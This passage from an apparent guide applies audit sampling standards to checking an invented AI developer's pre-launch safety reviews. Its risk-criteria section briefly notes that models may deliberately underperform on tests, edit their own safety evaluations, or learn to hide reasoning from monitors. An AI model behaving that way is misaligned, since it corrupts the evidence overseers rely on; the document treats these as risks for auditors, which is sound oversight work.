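This objection rules out a single rate for the year, but the auditor can still sample each half separately, and the formula works for each sample. If 20 of the 40 launches fell in each half, 5 percent of a half would be one launch. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one deviation in a half, the auditor would need to check 19 of its 20 files. That comes to 38 files for the year, only two fewer than checking them all.

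A yearly rate also omits the order of events. The statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) points out in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* that swapping any two observations leaves an average unchanged, and he recommends simple charts that keep the original sequence. Four late reviews give the same 10 percent rate whether they are scattered over the year or all fall in the last two weeks of December. A chart of approval and launch dates would show the difference.

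### Failures with a common cause

The December failures in that example probably had one cause. Perhaps the only person who could approve cybersecurity tests was on leave, or the company had promised customers four products by the end of the year. A developer's safety reviews depend on a few people and on deadlines shared by several launches, so one failure makes others more likely.

A random sample of a fixed list can still detect deviations that share a cause. If a missing reviewer caused 4 deviations among the 40 launches, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them 98.5 percent of the time. For a given list and sample size, that chance depends only on the number of deviations, and a shared cause tends to produce several. Once the auditor has found one, its nature and cause, which the PCAOB instructs auditors to consider, become more useful than the deviation rate. The auditor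 can ask who was absent and then read every file from the same weeks.

When failures share a cause and fall in the same month, an auditor who selects files in blocks can miss all of them. For example, an auditor who reads everything from March, May and September will see none of the failures that occurred in December. The AICPA considers a sample of a few such blocks generally inadequate.

It is also a problem for conclusions about the future. Deming distinguishes enumerative studies, which describe the items on a list, from analytic studies, which support decisions about the process that produced them. Counting the defective parts in a delivery is enumerative, whereas deciding whether to keep the machine that made them is analytic. Examining every item fully answers an enumerative question, apart from mistakes in the examination, but it does not settle an analytic one, because nobody can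 observe the conditions under which the process will run next.

An auditor who reports that the developer reviewed its launches properly last year makes an enumerative claim (a claim about a fixed set of launches), which a random sample can support. A customer or regulator who reads the report probably wants to know whether the developer will review its next model properly. Suppose the auditor reads all 40 files and finds no deviations. If the launches were 40 independent trials of an unchanging process, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the process's failure rate would be 7.2 percent. But if the same people had reviewed the launches in eight batches of five, and the reviews in each batch always succeeded or failed together, the auditor would have only eight independent trials, and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 percent.

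Even that figure assumes that next year resembles last year. Deming describes tests on a railway that hauled iron ore pellets. The tests showed little connection between the length of a train and the average load per car. The results were useful because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that the pattern would continue, which they could not have learned from statistical theory. Similarly, somebody who knows the developer has to judge whether its staff, workload and policy will stay much the same. When reviews share a common cause, a sample can therefore still describe the past year's list, but it can't forecast future reviews.

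### When one failure is too many

A tolerable rate of 5 percent makes sense for invoices, because a company can survive a few unapproved payments and the auditor has other ways to check the accounts. Among 40 launches, it means accepting 2 that did not get the prescribed review. If one of those models could help someone build a weapon, knowing that the other 38 were reviewed would reassure few readers.

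This objection rules out sampling when the auditor must be certain that there isn't even one deviation. The auditor needs 38 files for 95 percent confidence and all 40 for certainty, so adjusting the formula can't help. According to the PCAOB, auditors accept some uncertainty because examining everything takes time and money, which they weigh against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If that doesn't justify any uncertainty, they have to examine all the data. The PCAOB adds that this is seldom the case, but it was writing about financial accounts, and the invented developer's auditor would only have to examine two more files to go from 38 to 40.

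The objection applies only to deviations that serious. An auditor may reasonably tolerate two late signatures a year on minor updates, and sampling can be adequate for such launches.

### What random selection still offers

An auditor who selects files at random can state the chance of having missed a given number of deviations, whatever the sample size, and anyone can check the calculation. Without random selection, readers have only the auditor's opinion that the chosen files were typical. Deming considers judgment samples in enumerative work worth no more than "the reputation of the man that signs the report".

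It also helps keep auditors from favoring launches they have heard of, files that are easy to read or teams that answer quickly. The AICPA permits haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without conscious bias, but warns against patterns such as leaving out the first and last items. It does not accept haphazard selection for statistical sampling, because nobody can calculate the probability of selecting the resulting sample.

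Choosing launches at fixed intervals can also produce an unrepresentative sample. In the AICPA's example, a construction company lists its employees in teams, each with one crew leader followed by nine workers. An auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none. Similarly, if a developer usually follows a major release with four small updates, taking every fifth launch in date order could select most of the major releases or very few of them.

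GAO prefers statistical sampling because it lets the auditor determine the sample size, select the items and evaluate the results objectively. In the same passage, GAO acknowledges that the sample size depends on subjective decisions about risk and materiality. For launches, those decisions include the tolerable rate and the definition of a deviation, so calculation cannot resolve a dispute about either.

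The strongest practical argument for random selection may be that the developer can't predict which files the auditor will read. If an auditor always reads the flagship files, staff can keep those in good order and neglect the rest. With a random sample of 25 from 40, every team knows that its launch has a 62.5 percent chance of selection. The auditor copies the review files before drawing the sample, so that nobody can repair a selected file afterwards. The auditor also records the seed, the starting number for the random-number software, so that others can repeat the draw and confirm that it was done honestly.

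### Adding earlier evidence

Before opening a file, the auditor usually has some evidence about the review, such as a good result in last year's audit or a test of the software that blocks unapproved models. The upper limit in attribute sampling leaves out this evidence, but a Bayesian analysis includes it. The auditor first assigns a probability to each possible deviation rate. These probabilities form the prior, and the auditor then updates them according to how well each rate explains the results from the files.

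A common prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has an average rate of a / (a + b). After n files with d deviations, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + d, b + n − d). The calculation is easy, but the answer can depend heavily on the prior. The table shows what three auditors with different priors would conclude from the same 25 files, none of which has a deviation.

| Prior | Average rate before reading | Probability afterwards that the underlying rate exceeds 5 percent | Probability that the other 15 files are all in order |
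|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 34), confident | 3% | 5% | 80% |
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| Beta(2, 8), skeptical | 20% | 49% | 48% |

After reading 25 files instead of 59, the confident auditor can report a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 5 percent, but this auditor was already 83 percent sure before opening the first file. The skeptic has read the same files and still thinks the chance that the rate is below 5 percent is roughly even. Treating every rate as equally likely is not neutral, because it assumes that half of all launches would deviate on average.

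An auditor who uses a prior has to defend it to people who may not share it. Last year's result is weaker evidence if the policy or the reviewers have changed since. The developer has an interest in a favorable prior, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may have one too. To guard against this, the auditor can write down the prior and the reasons for it before reading any files, and also report the results under a skeptical prior.

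Financial auditors already make a similar trade without calling it Bayesian. In an appendix to its sampling standard, the PCAOB gives a formula that some auditors use when planning tests of account balances. The auditor divides the overall risk he or she is willing to accept by three other risks: that a misstatement occurs at all, that the company's controls fail to catch it, and that the auditor's other procedures miss it too. With an overall risk of 5 percent and the other risks at 100, 50 and 30 percent, the test may run a risk of

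0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33 percent.

If an auditor of launches could accept a risk of 33 percent, the large-population formula would require 22 files instead of 59. However, one input to the PCAOB's formula is the reliability of the company's controls, which is what the auditor of launches is trying to find out. The PCAOB also cautions that the formula is not meant to include every factor.

The Bayesian calculation in the table has the same weakness as the simpler formulas because it assumes that one underlying rate applies to all 40 launches. An auditor could give flagships and prompt edits different rates, but would then need a prior for each and an assumption about how the rates are related, with even fewer files to test them against. Even under the confident prior, there is a 20 percent chance that at least one of the 15 unread files contains a deviation. An auditor who can't accept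 that chance would do better to read those files than to argue about the prior.

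## Sample sizes for infrequent controls and when to test every event

Financial auditors often test controls that operate only a few times a year, such as a quarterly check of who can log in to the payroll system. They can't draw a sample of 59 from four checks, so audit firms keep tables that give much smaller sample sizes based on how often a control operates. The hypothetical developer's auditor might be tempted to use one of these tables because there are only 40 registered launches to test.

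### The usual numbers

The AICPA suggests sample sizes for weekly, monthly and quarterly controls. In its 2023 review, the FRC set them beside the minimum sample sizes at seven large audit firms in the UK, including PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY:

| How often the control operates | Suggested sample | Range of minimums at the seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 5–9 | 4–11 |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 2–4 |
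| Quarterly | 2 | 1–3 |

The comparison has no row for yearly controls. A control that operates once a year gives the auditor only one item to test, so there is nothing to sample.

No auditing standard requires these numbers. The FRC notes that ISA (UK) 530, the UK version of the international sampling standard, doesn't prescribe a statistical model, and the PCAOB's standard gives no sample sizes by frequency. The AICPA's figures are suggestions, and the firms' figures are internal policy. Some firms let audit teams go above the minimum, for example if they have found other weaknesses in the company's controls, but don't accept a team's judgment that the risk is low as a reason to go below it.

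Firms use larger samples for controls that operate more often. The seven UK firms test between 10 and 60 operations of a control that runs several times a day, though they seldom use the extremes. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at the world's four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. The five firms that gave figures normally plan for no deviations, want 90 to 95 percent confidence and tolerate a deviation rate of 5 to 10 percent, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm accepts as little as 60 percent confidence in some audits. The survey is more than ten years old and describes the firms' policies, not what their audit teams did.

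GAO's tables, in which the smallest sample is 45 items, are meant for controls that operate more often than weekly and for populations of more than 5,000. A specialist can calculate a reduced sample for a smaller population, but GAO says the reduction is generally small unless the sample would be more than 10 percent of the population. The invented developer has only 40 registered launches, so a 45-item sample would far exceed that percentage.

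### How little a small sample can find

If one of a quarterly control's four operations deviated and the auditor tests two of them, the chance of finding the deviation is one half. The table below gives the corresponding chance for the other frequencies. Its last column shows how many items an auditor would need to test for 90 percent confidence that no more than 10 percent of the operations deviated, a standard at the lenient end of the usual policies in the survey.

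| Control | Operations a year | Suggested sample | Chance of finding a single deviation | Items needed for 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | 5–9 | 10–17% | 16 |
| Monthly | 12 | 2–4 | 17–33% | 8 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 50% | 4 |

Even at the top of each range, the suggested sample is only about half of what the calculation requires. An auditor can't justify the difference by calling the sample nonstatistical, because the PCAOB says that a properly applied nonstatistical sample will ordinarily be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. Testing two items out of four can be enough only if the auditor has other reasons to believe that the control works.

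### Why two items are sometimes enough

One such reason is that many calendar controls work the same way every time. For example, the same accountant compares the same cash book with the same bank's statement each month. An auditor who has seen this done properly in March and October has good grounds to expect that it was also done properly in June.

GAO applies similar reasoning to organizations with several offices. An auditor may be able to treat the offices as one population if their controls are part of a single overall system. To decide, the auditor can look at how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can change them significantly, and how closely the central office supervises. A developer whose product teams each run their own launch reviews could easily fail this test. The auditor would then have to sample each team separately, and with only a few launches per team, that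 would mean reading nearly every file.

Financial auditors also have evidence beyond the sample. GAO generally uses a 90 percent confidence level for samples of controls because auditors also learn about those controls from interviews, observation, walk-throughs (following one case through the whole process) and tests of the accounts themselves. If the accountant skipped the June comparison and some cash is missing, a test of the cash balance may still reveal the loss.

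An audit of launch reviews has no equivalent backup. In a financial audit, the controls are a means of getting the accounts right, but here the auditor's conclusion is about the control itself. Even if a released model passed every new safety test the auditor arranged, that wouldn't show that anyone reviewed the model before release.

Even financial auditors can rely too much on other evidence when deciding how many items to test. The FRC's inspectors found teams that had claimed assurance from other procedures with little or no explanation and had then selected too few items to reach a conclusion. These findings concern tests of account balances and come from eight current inspections and some earlier ones, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

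The small sample sizes also apply only when the auditor expects no deviations. At two of the UK firms, allowing for one deviation in a control that operates many times a day raises the sample from 25 items to 40. In GAO's table, it raises the sample from 45 to 78. A quarterly control operates only four times a year, so one deviation in a sample of two means that at least a quarter of the year's operations went wrong.

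Expecting no deviations in launch reviews may be optimistic. GAO says a control is generally more likely to be effective the more often staff apply it, and less likely if the person applying it has too much work. People who review two flagship models a year get little practice, and the public deadline for each one puts them under a lot of pressure.

According to the FRC, six of the seven audit firms derive their sample sizes for controls at least partly from the AICPA's guide, while the seventh doesn't use a statistical model. Some firms at first struggled to explain how they had developed their sampling methods from the underlying statistics, often because they had done so long ago, in some cases decades.

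### Forty launches in a calendar table

A launch review has no fixed frequency because it happens whenever a team wants to launch something. An auditor can still find a row in the table by counting the year's events and choosing the nearest frequency. The invented developer had 40 events, which is closer to 52 than to 12, so its review would count as a weekly control and the auditor would test between 5 and 9 files.

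Some auditors of technology companies already have separate sample-size tables for infrequent events. Linford & Co, which examines the controls of companies that provide services to others, has one guideline table for populations of 250 or more and another for infrequent controls and small populations of transactions. An auditor can use the second table without treating events as if they followed a calendar, but a small sample of a given size from 40 launches is equally likely to miss a deviation whichever table the auditor used.

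Suppose the auditor tests 8 of the 40 files, chosen at random. If one launch deviated, the auditor has a 20 percent chance of finding it. With two deviations, the chance of finding at least one is 36 percent, and with four it is 61 percent. If all 8 files are in order, the auditor can say with 90 percent confidence only that no more than 9 of the 40 launches deviated. To be equally confident that no more than 4 launches (10 percent) deviated, the auditor would have to read 14 files and find all of them in order.

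The calendar comparison is also doubtful because a weekly control gives its operators roughly the same amount of work each week, while launches are unevenly spaced. If a developer makes 9 of its 40 launches in the week before a conference, its reviewers have to do nearly three months' work in a few days. They are most likely to skip a test then, yet a random sample of 8 files would include fewer than two of those launches on average.

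The sample size also depends on how the auditor groups the launches. A company might have 4 flagship releases and 36 minor updates a year. If the auditor treats them all as one weekly control and reads 8 files at random, there is a 39 percent chance that none of them concerns a flagship. If the auditor treats the flagship reviews as a separate quarterly control, the AICPA suggests reading 2 of the 4. That leaves two flagship reviews unread, which would be hard to defend if one of those models later caused harm.

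### All items, specific items or a sample

An auditor doesn't have to sample. According to the FRC, the UK version of the international standard on audit evidence, ISA (UK) 500, lists three ways to select what to test: all the items, specific items or a sample. An auditor who has tested a representative sample can project the result to the whole population, but one who has examined all the items doesn't need to.

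An auditor who selects specific items, perhaps because they are risky, can draw conclusions only about those items. GAO tells such an auditor to record how risky the untested items are and why the work done is enough to be satisfied with them. An auditor who reads only the files for flagship launches therefore still needs to explain why the minor updates are not a concern.

The three methods can be combined. In tests of account balances, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk. The auditor then samples only from the remaining items. An auditor of launches could do the same by reading the file for every flagship launch and sampling the updates. The sample's result would apply only to the updates, so combining the two groups into a single deviation rate would be wrong.

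According to *AU Section 9350*, an older PCAOB interpretation, an auditor who tests every item in one group and judges the other group insignificant is not sampling. Sampling begins when the auditor tests some items in the other group to reach a conclusion about all of them. Cut-off tests often involve no sampling because auditors examine all the significant transactions around the cut-off date.

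Auditors have to test some parts of a launch review without sampling. The PCAOB says that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend mainly on separating people's duties or that leave no documents behind. To test a rule that nobody may approve their own team's launch, for example, the auditor looks at who reported to whom during the year and who had permission to release a model, because reading more review files would add little.

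### When to read every file

According to the FRC, auditors commonly sample controls because testing every use of a control would be impractical. That is a good reason when staff approve 30,000 payments a year, but a much weaker one for 40 launches, especially since an auditor who wants more than a low level of assurance would have to read most of the files anyway.

The case for testing every event is stronger when a single unreviewed launch could do serious harm, or when launches differ so much that one file is little evidence about the next. A small population alone doesn't justify testing every event. If the 40 events were spelling corrections to a system prompt, reading 14 would be plenty.

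Earlier deviations are another reason to test every event. According to Christensen and colleagues, an auditor who finds a deviation in a sample can test more operations of the same control, look for another control that would have caught the failure, or conclude that the control doesn't work and test the accounts more heavily. Two of the firms allow a team to double its sample and accept the control if it finds no further deviations. An expert at another firm said that its teams usually don't extend the sample because they would probably find more deviations.

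Extending a sample gives a bad control a second chance to pass. Suppose that 4 of the 40 launches deviated and the auditor reads 8 files at random. The chance that none of the 8 deviates is 39 percent. If the auditor also reads another 8 whenever the first batch contains exactly one deviation, and accepts the review if the second batch is clean, the chance of accepting it rises to 57 percent. GAO therefore warns against using its standard tables to judge an extended sample and generally wants the auditor to consult a specialist first.

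With 40 files, it is simpler for the auditor to read the remaining 32, which leaves no sampling risk. The other two options are less useful here. Another control might have caught a dangerous model, but the review still failed, and the auditor has no accounts to test instead.

In a financial audit, GAO doesn't require auditors to test a control if earlier tests and what they have learned this year suggest it is unlikely to work. They report the weakness and rely on other tests. An auditor whose task is to report on the launch review must still test it, and has good reason to examine every launch if last year's sample contained failures.

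The main objection to a full examination is its cost. Reading the file on a flagship model properly may take a week, because the auditor has to follow the capability tests and find out whether anyone answered the reviewers' objections. But an auditor can examine every launch without examining every detail. For all 48 events on the invented developer's final list, the auditor can check three things fairly quickly:

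- whether a review took place
- whether somebody with the authority to stop the launch signed the approval
- whether the approval came before first exposure

Most of the dates are already in the reconciliation, so the auditor can do part of this work by comparing two columns in a spreadsheet, then decide separately which files to study in depth. Financial auditors similarly use one set of items for two tests. In the FRC's example, a team checks the amounts of 40 items but uses only 15 of them to test whether a report is complete. The auditor of launches also has to keep the two conclusions separate, because checking 48 signatures supports a statement about 48 approvals but not about the quality of 48 safety tests.

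Sampling is still sensible for large groups of similar, low-risk changes. If the developer made 600 routine prompt edits and one team reviewed them all with the same checklist, examining every one would take time the auditor could better spend on the flagship files.

### What a full examination can miss

Reading every file on the register removes sampling risk but not nonsampling risk. It would not have revealed the 8 events missing from the invented developer's register. The PCAOB warns that auditors may also fail to recognize a problem in a document they have examined.

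The PCAOB has amended the paragraph of its sampling standard that contains this warning, effective December 15, 2026, but the amendment is unlikely to change how many items an auditor should test. The current paragraph cites AS 1110, a standard on how audits relate to a firm's quality control. The PCAOB is rescinding AS 1110 on the same day, when its new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect, so the amendment probably just updates the reference.

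A review file can look complete and still fail to support the launch. Suppose it contains a full set of safety tests with good results and a signed approval dated the day before release, but the tests were run on the May snapshot and the company released the July one. An auditor who compares the hash in the test report with the hash of the released weights will find the mismatch, which an auditor who only checks that each document is present will miss.

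Reading more files can even make such mistakes more likely if it leaves less time for each one. Suppose one launch out of 40 deviated. An auditor who rushes through all 40 files might have a 60 percent chance of noticing the deviation, while one who reads a random 25 carefully enough never to overlook a deviation would have a 62.5 percent chance of finding it.

Two readers can reach very different results, as happened when New York's state comptroller rechecked the bias audits that the city's own department had reviewed. The PCAOB says that auditors can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level through measures such as adequate planning and supervision. For launches, a second person can read some of the files as a check, without seeing the first reader's notes. If the second reader finds deviations that the first missed, both should go back through the remaining files.

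A second reader can't find what was never recorded in the file. If a manager pressed the reviewers to drop an objection in a meeting without minutes, the documents may show only a unanimous approval. The auditor can ask the reviewers privately about such pressure or attend a few review meetings. GAO considers observation highly reliable evidence of what happened while the auditor was present, but not evidence that staff applied the control at any other time.

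## Selecting launches by risk

To save time, the invented developer's auditor studies only some of the 40 registered files in depth. The auditor divides the launches into groups, or strata, by how dangerous they are. The auditor then reads every file in the most dangerous strata and a random sample from the others. The 8 events missing from the register are handled separately.

Financial auditors often test key items first and then sample the rest, and all seven firms in the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023) let their teams do this. Inspectors found that the teams rarely recorded why an item was key. When they did, the reason was usually size, such as every item above half of a monetary threshold, with little or no explanation of why they chose half. Ranking launches by number of users would be just as easy, but it would put an internal deployment with two users at the bottom of the list, however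 risky it was. The auditor should therefore write down the criteria, and the reason for each, before sorting the launches.

### Six criteria

The first criterion is how much more the model can do than the last version that passed a full review. Delaney and colleagues warn that minor changes to internal models can add up to a much riskier system. They also count a large gain from further training an existing model as a reason for a new risk report. Low test scores don't rule out a large gain, because a model may deliberately underperform. The auditor can also ask how much further training the version had, and on what tasks.

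Breadth of access matters because more people might misuse a widely available model or be harmed by its mistakes. It is a poor guide to the risk of internal deployments, which have few users but often have powerful permissions. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models often have access to training infrastructure, model weights, security controls and the systems that run safety evaluations. A model that can edit those evaluations could corrupt the evidence for the next launch review. The auditor should therefore rank tools by what they let the model do. For example, permission to run code on the training servers adds much more risk than a calculator, which adds almost none.

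Weakened safeguards include loosened filters, versions that never refuse, and training that makes a model harder to monitor. The last is the easiest to overlook. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic has accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought at least twice, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training could teach a model to keep unwelcome reasoning out of the text that monitors read. An auditor who only compared filters and prompts would not notice it, so the auditor also has to ask the training team.

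Time pressure makes it more likely that reviewers skipped something. GAO (2026) lists changes in key staff and seasonal peaks in workload among the causes of deviations. The auditor can measure the pressure by counting the days between the last test result and the approval, and by counting how many other reviews were open that week. Knowing whether the company had already announced a release date also helps.

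The last criterion is an unusual approval route, such as a sign-off from someone who doesn't normally approve launches, or a team asking a second committee after the first refused. For federal spending, GAO suggests watching for large, round-number commitments near the end of the fiscal year, because an agency trying to keep its money may record orders it hasn't placed. A dozen launch approvals signed on one afternoon would be suspicious in the same way.

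The first four criteria concern how much harm a launch could do, and the other two concern how likely it is that the review went wrong. One serious concern about harm is enough to put a launch in a stratum that the auditor tests in full. This rule is better than scoring each launch from 0 to 3 on all six criteria and adding up the points, because a total can hide a serious problem. A version with every safeguard removed and nothing else unusual would score 3, while a launch with a mild concern for each criterion would score 6. The auditor can use time pressure and approval routes to pick individual files from the other strata.

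### Low ratings that hide events

Suppose the developer rates each launch as high, medium or low risk and gives the low-rated ones a shorter review. The auditor could save work by basing the strata on these ratings, but wrong ratings would be hard to discover. A launch wrongly rated low gets fewer safety tests, so its file contains less evidence of the mistake. The auditor then puts it in the stratum from which it reads the fewest files. A team in a hurry also has a reason to prefer a low rating. An employee at the invented developer had filed a prompt edit as a spelling correction, although it also removed an instruction to refuse certain requests.

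The auditor therefore assigns each launch to a stratum based on the facts of the launch. The configuration history and access records show whether a launch involved new weights, tools, filters or users, so the auditor can check these points for every launch. Judging a capability gain takes longer, so the auditor does it only for the files selected for testing. For each of those files, the auditor rates the launch using the evidence available beforehand and only then looks at the developer's rating.

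The auditor has to record separately whether the file shows that the risk rating was right and whether it shows that the reviewers completed every step of their review. The rating may be wrong even if they completed every step of the shorter review. In that case, the launch also counts as a deviation if the policy required a full review for that kind of launch.

If a launch turns out to have the wrong rating, the auditor should still count it in the stratum it was drawn from when calculating results. Moving it to a riskier stratum would remove the failure from the original stratum's sample and make the low-rated launches look better than they were. The auditor should instead check the ratings of all the remaining launches in that stratum. Exemption decisions need their own sample because teams don't rate the changes they exempt.

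### Twenty-six tests

The PCAOB allows an auditor to test every item in a stratum. This might be appropriate, for example, when there are only a few large items, or when there is a significant risk that other selections can't address. Both examples fit the developer's 4 new frontier models. The auditor also tests all 6 registered internal deployments, because these models have powerful permissions or reduced safeguards and nobody outside the company can examine them.

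That leaves 10 modified versions, such as fine-tuned or compressed models, and 20 minor updates, such as a snapshot with a little more training or a model given a calculator. The PCAOB suggests grouping items by, among other things, the controls that apply to them. These two groups fit that advice because modified versions go through a full set of safety tests, while minor updates go through a checklist.

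The auditor wants at least a 90 percent chance of finding a deviation if 2 of the 10 modified versions deviated, or if 4 of the 20 minor updates did. By the small-population formula, the chance that a random sample of 7 modified versions misses both deviations is

C(8, 7) / C(10, 7) = 8 / 120 = 6.7 percent,

so the chance of finding at least one is 93.3 percent. With 6 files it would be only 86.7 percent. For 9 minor updates, the chance of missing all four deviations is

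C(16, 9) / C(20, 9) = 11,440 / 167,960 = 6.8 percent,

which leaves a 93.2 percent chance of finding one. A sample of 8 would fall just short, at 89.8 percent.

| Stratum | Launches | Files tested | What the auditor can say if all those files are in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | 4 | 4 | None of the 4 deviated |
| Internal deployments | 6 | 6 | None of the 6 deviated |
| Modified versions | 10 | 7 | With at least 90 percent confidence, no more than 1 of the 10 deviated |
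| Minor updates | 20 | 9 | With at least 90 percent confidence, no more than 3 of the 20 deviated |

The first two statements are facts about the year, apart from any mistakes in reading the files. The other two are inferences, and each applies only to its own stratum. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* illustrates the same limit with an account in which a fifth of the items hold 90 percent of the money. An auditor who samples that fifth can draw a conclusion about that 90 percent but needs other evidence for the rest. Launches have no common unit like money, so the auditor can't claim that the 10 fully tested files cover a given percentage of the year's risk.

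Three deviations among 20 minor updates is 15 percent, which is more than most auditors would tolerate in a payments system. The auditor would need to read 11 files to claim that no more than 2 of the 20 deviated, and 14 files to claim that no more than 1 did. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm the worst minor update could have done.

The auditor may also want to read a file from these strata because its approval looked rushed or irregular. If the auditor sets that file aside before the random draw, the sample represents only the remaining launches, for example 19 minor updates instead of 20. The auditor can't generalize from files picked for their risk to other launches, even if ten of them are clean.

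The plan leaves 14 files unread, 3 from modified versions and 11 from minor updates. If a modified version takes a day to read and a minor update half a day, reading them all would take eight and a half days. An auditor who has the time should read them and replace both inferences with facts. Otherwise, it makes sense to spend those days on the frontier models, where checking the safety tests properly takes longest.

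### Compared with 26 files at random

The auditor could also have drawn 26 files at random from all 40. On average, half of them would be minor updates, and the draw would have only a 16 percent chance of including all 4 frontier models. The table shows how likely each method is to find at least one deviation.

| Deviations in the year | Planned strata | 26 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frontier model or internal deployment | 100% | 65% |
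| 1 modified version | 70% | 65% |
| 2 modified versions | 93% | 88% |
| 1 minor update | 45% | 65% |
| 4 minor updates | 93% | 99% |

The plan is worse than a simple random sample at finding failures among the minor updates, and it gives a slightly looser limit on the total. If all 26 files are in order, the random sample supports the claim, with 90 percent confidence, that no more than 2 of the 40 launches deviated. Under the plan the limit is 3, since all three could be among the minor updates. An auditor who only wanted to count deviations should prefer the random sample. But if just one frontier model had gone unreviewed, the random sample would have a 35 percent chance of missing it, and most readers of the audit would care far more about that than about the difference between 2 and 3.

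### What each kind of selection can find

The PCAOB says that auditors often know of accounts and transactions that are more likely to contain misstatements, and that sampling is especially useful for those they have no special knowledge about. By that reasoning, an auditor of safety reviews should read the files for flagship models because of what those models can do, and select randomly where no launch stands out.

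However, the launches that could do the most harm may also get the most careful reviews. Senior managers, journalists and regulators all pay attention to a flagship model, which gives its reviewers a strong reason to be careful, while nobody outside the team may ever ask about a small update. An auditor who reads only the reviews of the most dangerous launches could therefore form too favorable a view of how the company usually reviews its models.

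Targeting also depends on what the auditor already suspects. If all of last year's problems concerned cyberattacks, this year's criteria may favor models that can write code, and a careless change to a medical chatbot would get little attention. A random draw doesn't depend on those suspicions. In the invented developer's plan, the 16 randomly chosen files are partly a check on the criteria. If they contain several deviations and the 10 high-risk files contain none, the auditor has learned that reviewers neglect launches they consider safe. The criteria may still correctly identify potential harm, but next year's sample of minor updates should be larger.

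A mixed plan still has some of the weaknesses of its parts. For example, the invented developer's auditor would miss a single bad minor update more often than not. But the plan places this risk on the launches where a single failure is likely to do the least damage, and the auditor can calculate how large the risk is.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Every team that releases a frontier model will know that the auditor will read its file. That is fine if the team responds by doing a proper review, but not if it tries to get its launch classified as a minor update, which would lower the chance of the file being read from 100 percent to 45 percent. The auditor can tell the developer the criteria but should decide alone which launches meet them, and should compare each launch with the configuration history before accepting its classification.

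AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* lists choosing audit procedures unpredictably as one possible response to broad risks. For launches, the auditor might read one extra group in full each year, such as everything approved in a certain month, without announcing it in advance. Random draws also need protection from hand-picking, because the developer's staff may learn which kinds of file a person tends to pick. The FRC found audit teams that had entered "Random" in their sample calculators and then picked the items by hand.

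### Selecting during the year

Reading some files during the year lets the auditor examine them while the logs and chat messages still exist and the reviewers still remember what happened. But the auditor also needs evidence from the rest of the year to reach a conclusion about all of it. According to the FRC, an auditor who tests controls partway through a period must find out about significant changes made to them afterwards and decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months.

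Drawing a fixed number of files each quarter is simple, but it can distort the sample. If the developer makes 3 minor updates in the first quarter and 9 in the last, and the auditor reads 2 from each quarter, a first-quarter update has a 67 percent chance of selection and a last-quarter update has a 22 percent chance. To correct for this, the auditor would have to treat each quarter as its own stratum, with even fewer files in each.

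A better method gives every minor update an equal chance of being read. When the auditor learns of an update, they first assign it to a stratum, then have a computer give it a secret random number between 0 and 1. The auditor immediately reads any file whose number is below 0.3, which should be about 6 of 20. After the year ends, the auditor reads more files in ascending order of their numbers until the 9 lowest are done. If more than 9 numbers fall below 0.3, the sample is larger. Because the numbers are secret, nobody at the developer can tell during the year whether an unread file will be read later.

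Early testing may also change how reviewers behave. The PCAOB warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching. If reviewers become more careful after the auditor's first visit in April, the company benefits, but the files from before April are better evidence of how it conducts reviews when no auditor is watching.

### When a sampled file deviates

Suppose the auditor finds one deviation among the 9 sampled minor updates. Its file is complete and its approval was timely, but the reviewers used safety tests from an older snapshot. The AUASB points out that the sample's deviation rate is the best estimate for the stratum, so one in 9 suggests that about 2 of the 20 deviated. But the auditor can now say with 90 percent confidence only that no more than 6 of the 20 deviated, instead of no more than 3. To allow for one deviation and still claim no more than 3,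 the auditor would have had to plan for 14 files.

The auditor finishes reading the original sample even if the first file fails. GAO requires this in tests of compliance with laws, and for launches it also shows whether the failures resemble each other. The auditor then asks why the first file failed. For example, a script that attaches test results to review files may have started copying them from the wrong folder in September.

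If so, the auditor lists every launch in all four strata for which reviewers used the script after that date, and checks each one. The AUASB describes this approach for deviations that share a feature such as a location, product line or period. It can find failures much faster than a larger random sample, but the auditor does not pick the additional files at random, so clean results from them do not lower the limit for the other minor updates.

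The cause also affects how much else the auditor should doubt. A faulty script that attached old results is an ordinary error, but if someone attached them because the new ones were bad, the auditor has to reconsider other files by the same people, including those that seemed in order. The PCAOB says that finding an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than finding an error.

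The AUASB also mentions asking management to investigate misstatements and look for more. This is worth doing because the developer's engineers may be able to trace the script's mistakes in an hour. The auditor still has to check their answer against the test records, because the engineers may have written the script or approved the launches.

If the cause remains unclear, or the auditor wants a firmer conclusion about the stratum, the auditor needs to read more files. GAO tells auditors who expand a compliance sample to continue from the random number that produced the original sample, so that they can't choose convenient additions. But with only 11 minor updates left, the auditor may as well read them all, which takes five or six days and replaces a limit of 6 deviations with an exact count. After a deviation among the 7 modified versions, the auditor would have only 3 more files to read.

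The auditor does not need to project a deviation found in a fully tested stratum, because they have already read every file there. But its cause may also have affected launches outside that stratum. If the reviewers of one frontier model skipped a test because the only specialist had left the company in May, the auditor should find out who did that specialist's work on the modified versions approved after May, and read the files for those versions too.

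## Handling missing events and stating the conclusion

The invented developer's auditor has read 26 of the 40 registered files. Suppose all 26 are in order, and all 40 launches have an authorized approval dated before first exposure. The auditor still has to explain the 8 events missing from the register, because they largely determine what the auditor can conclude about the year.

### Four kinds of missing event

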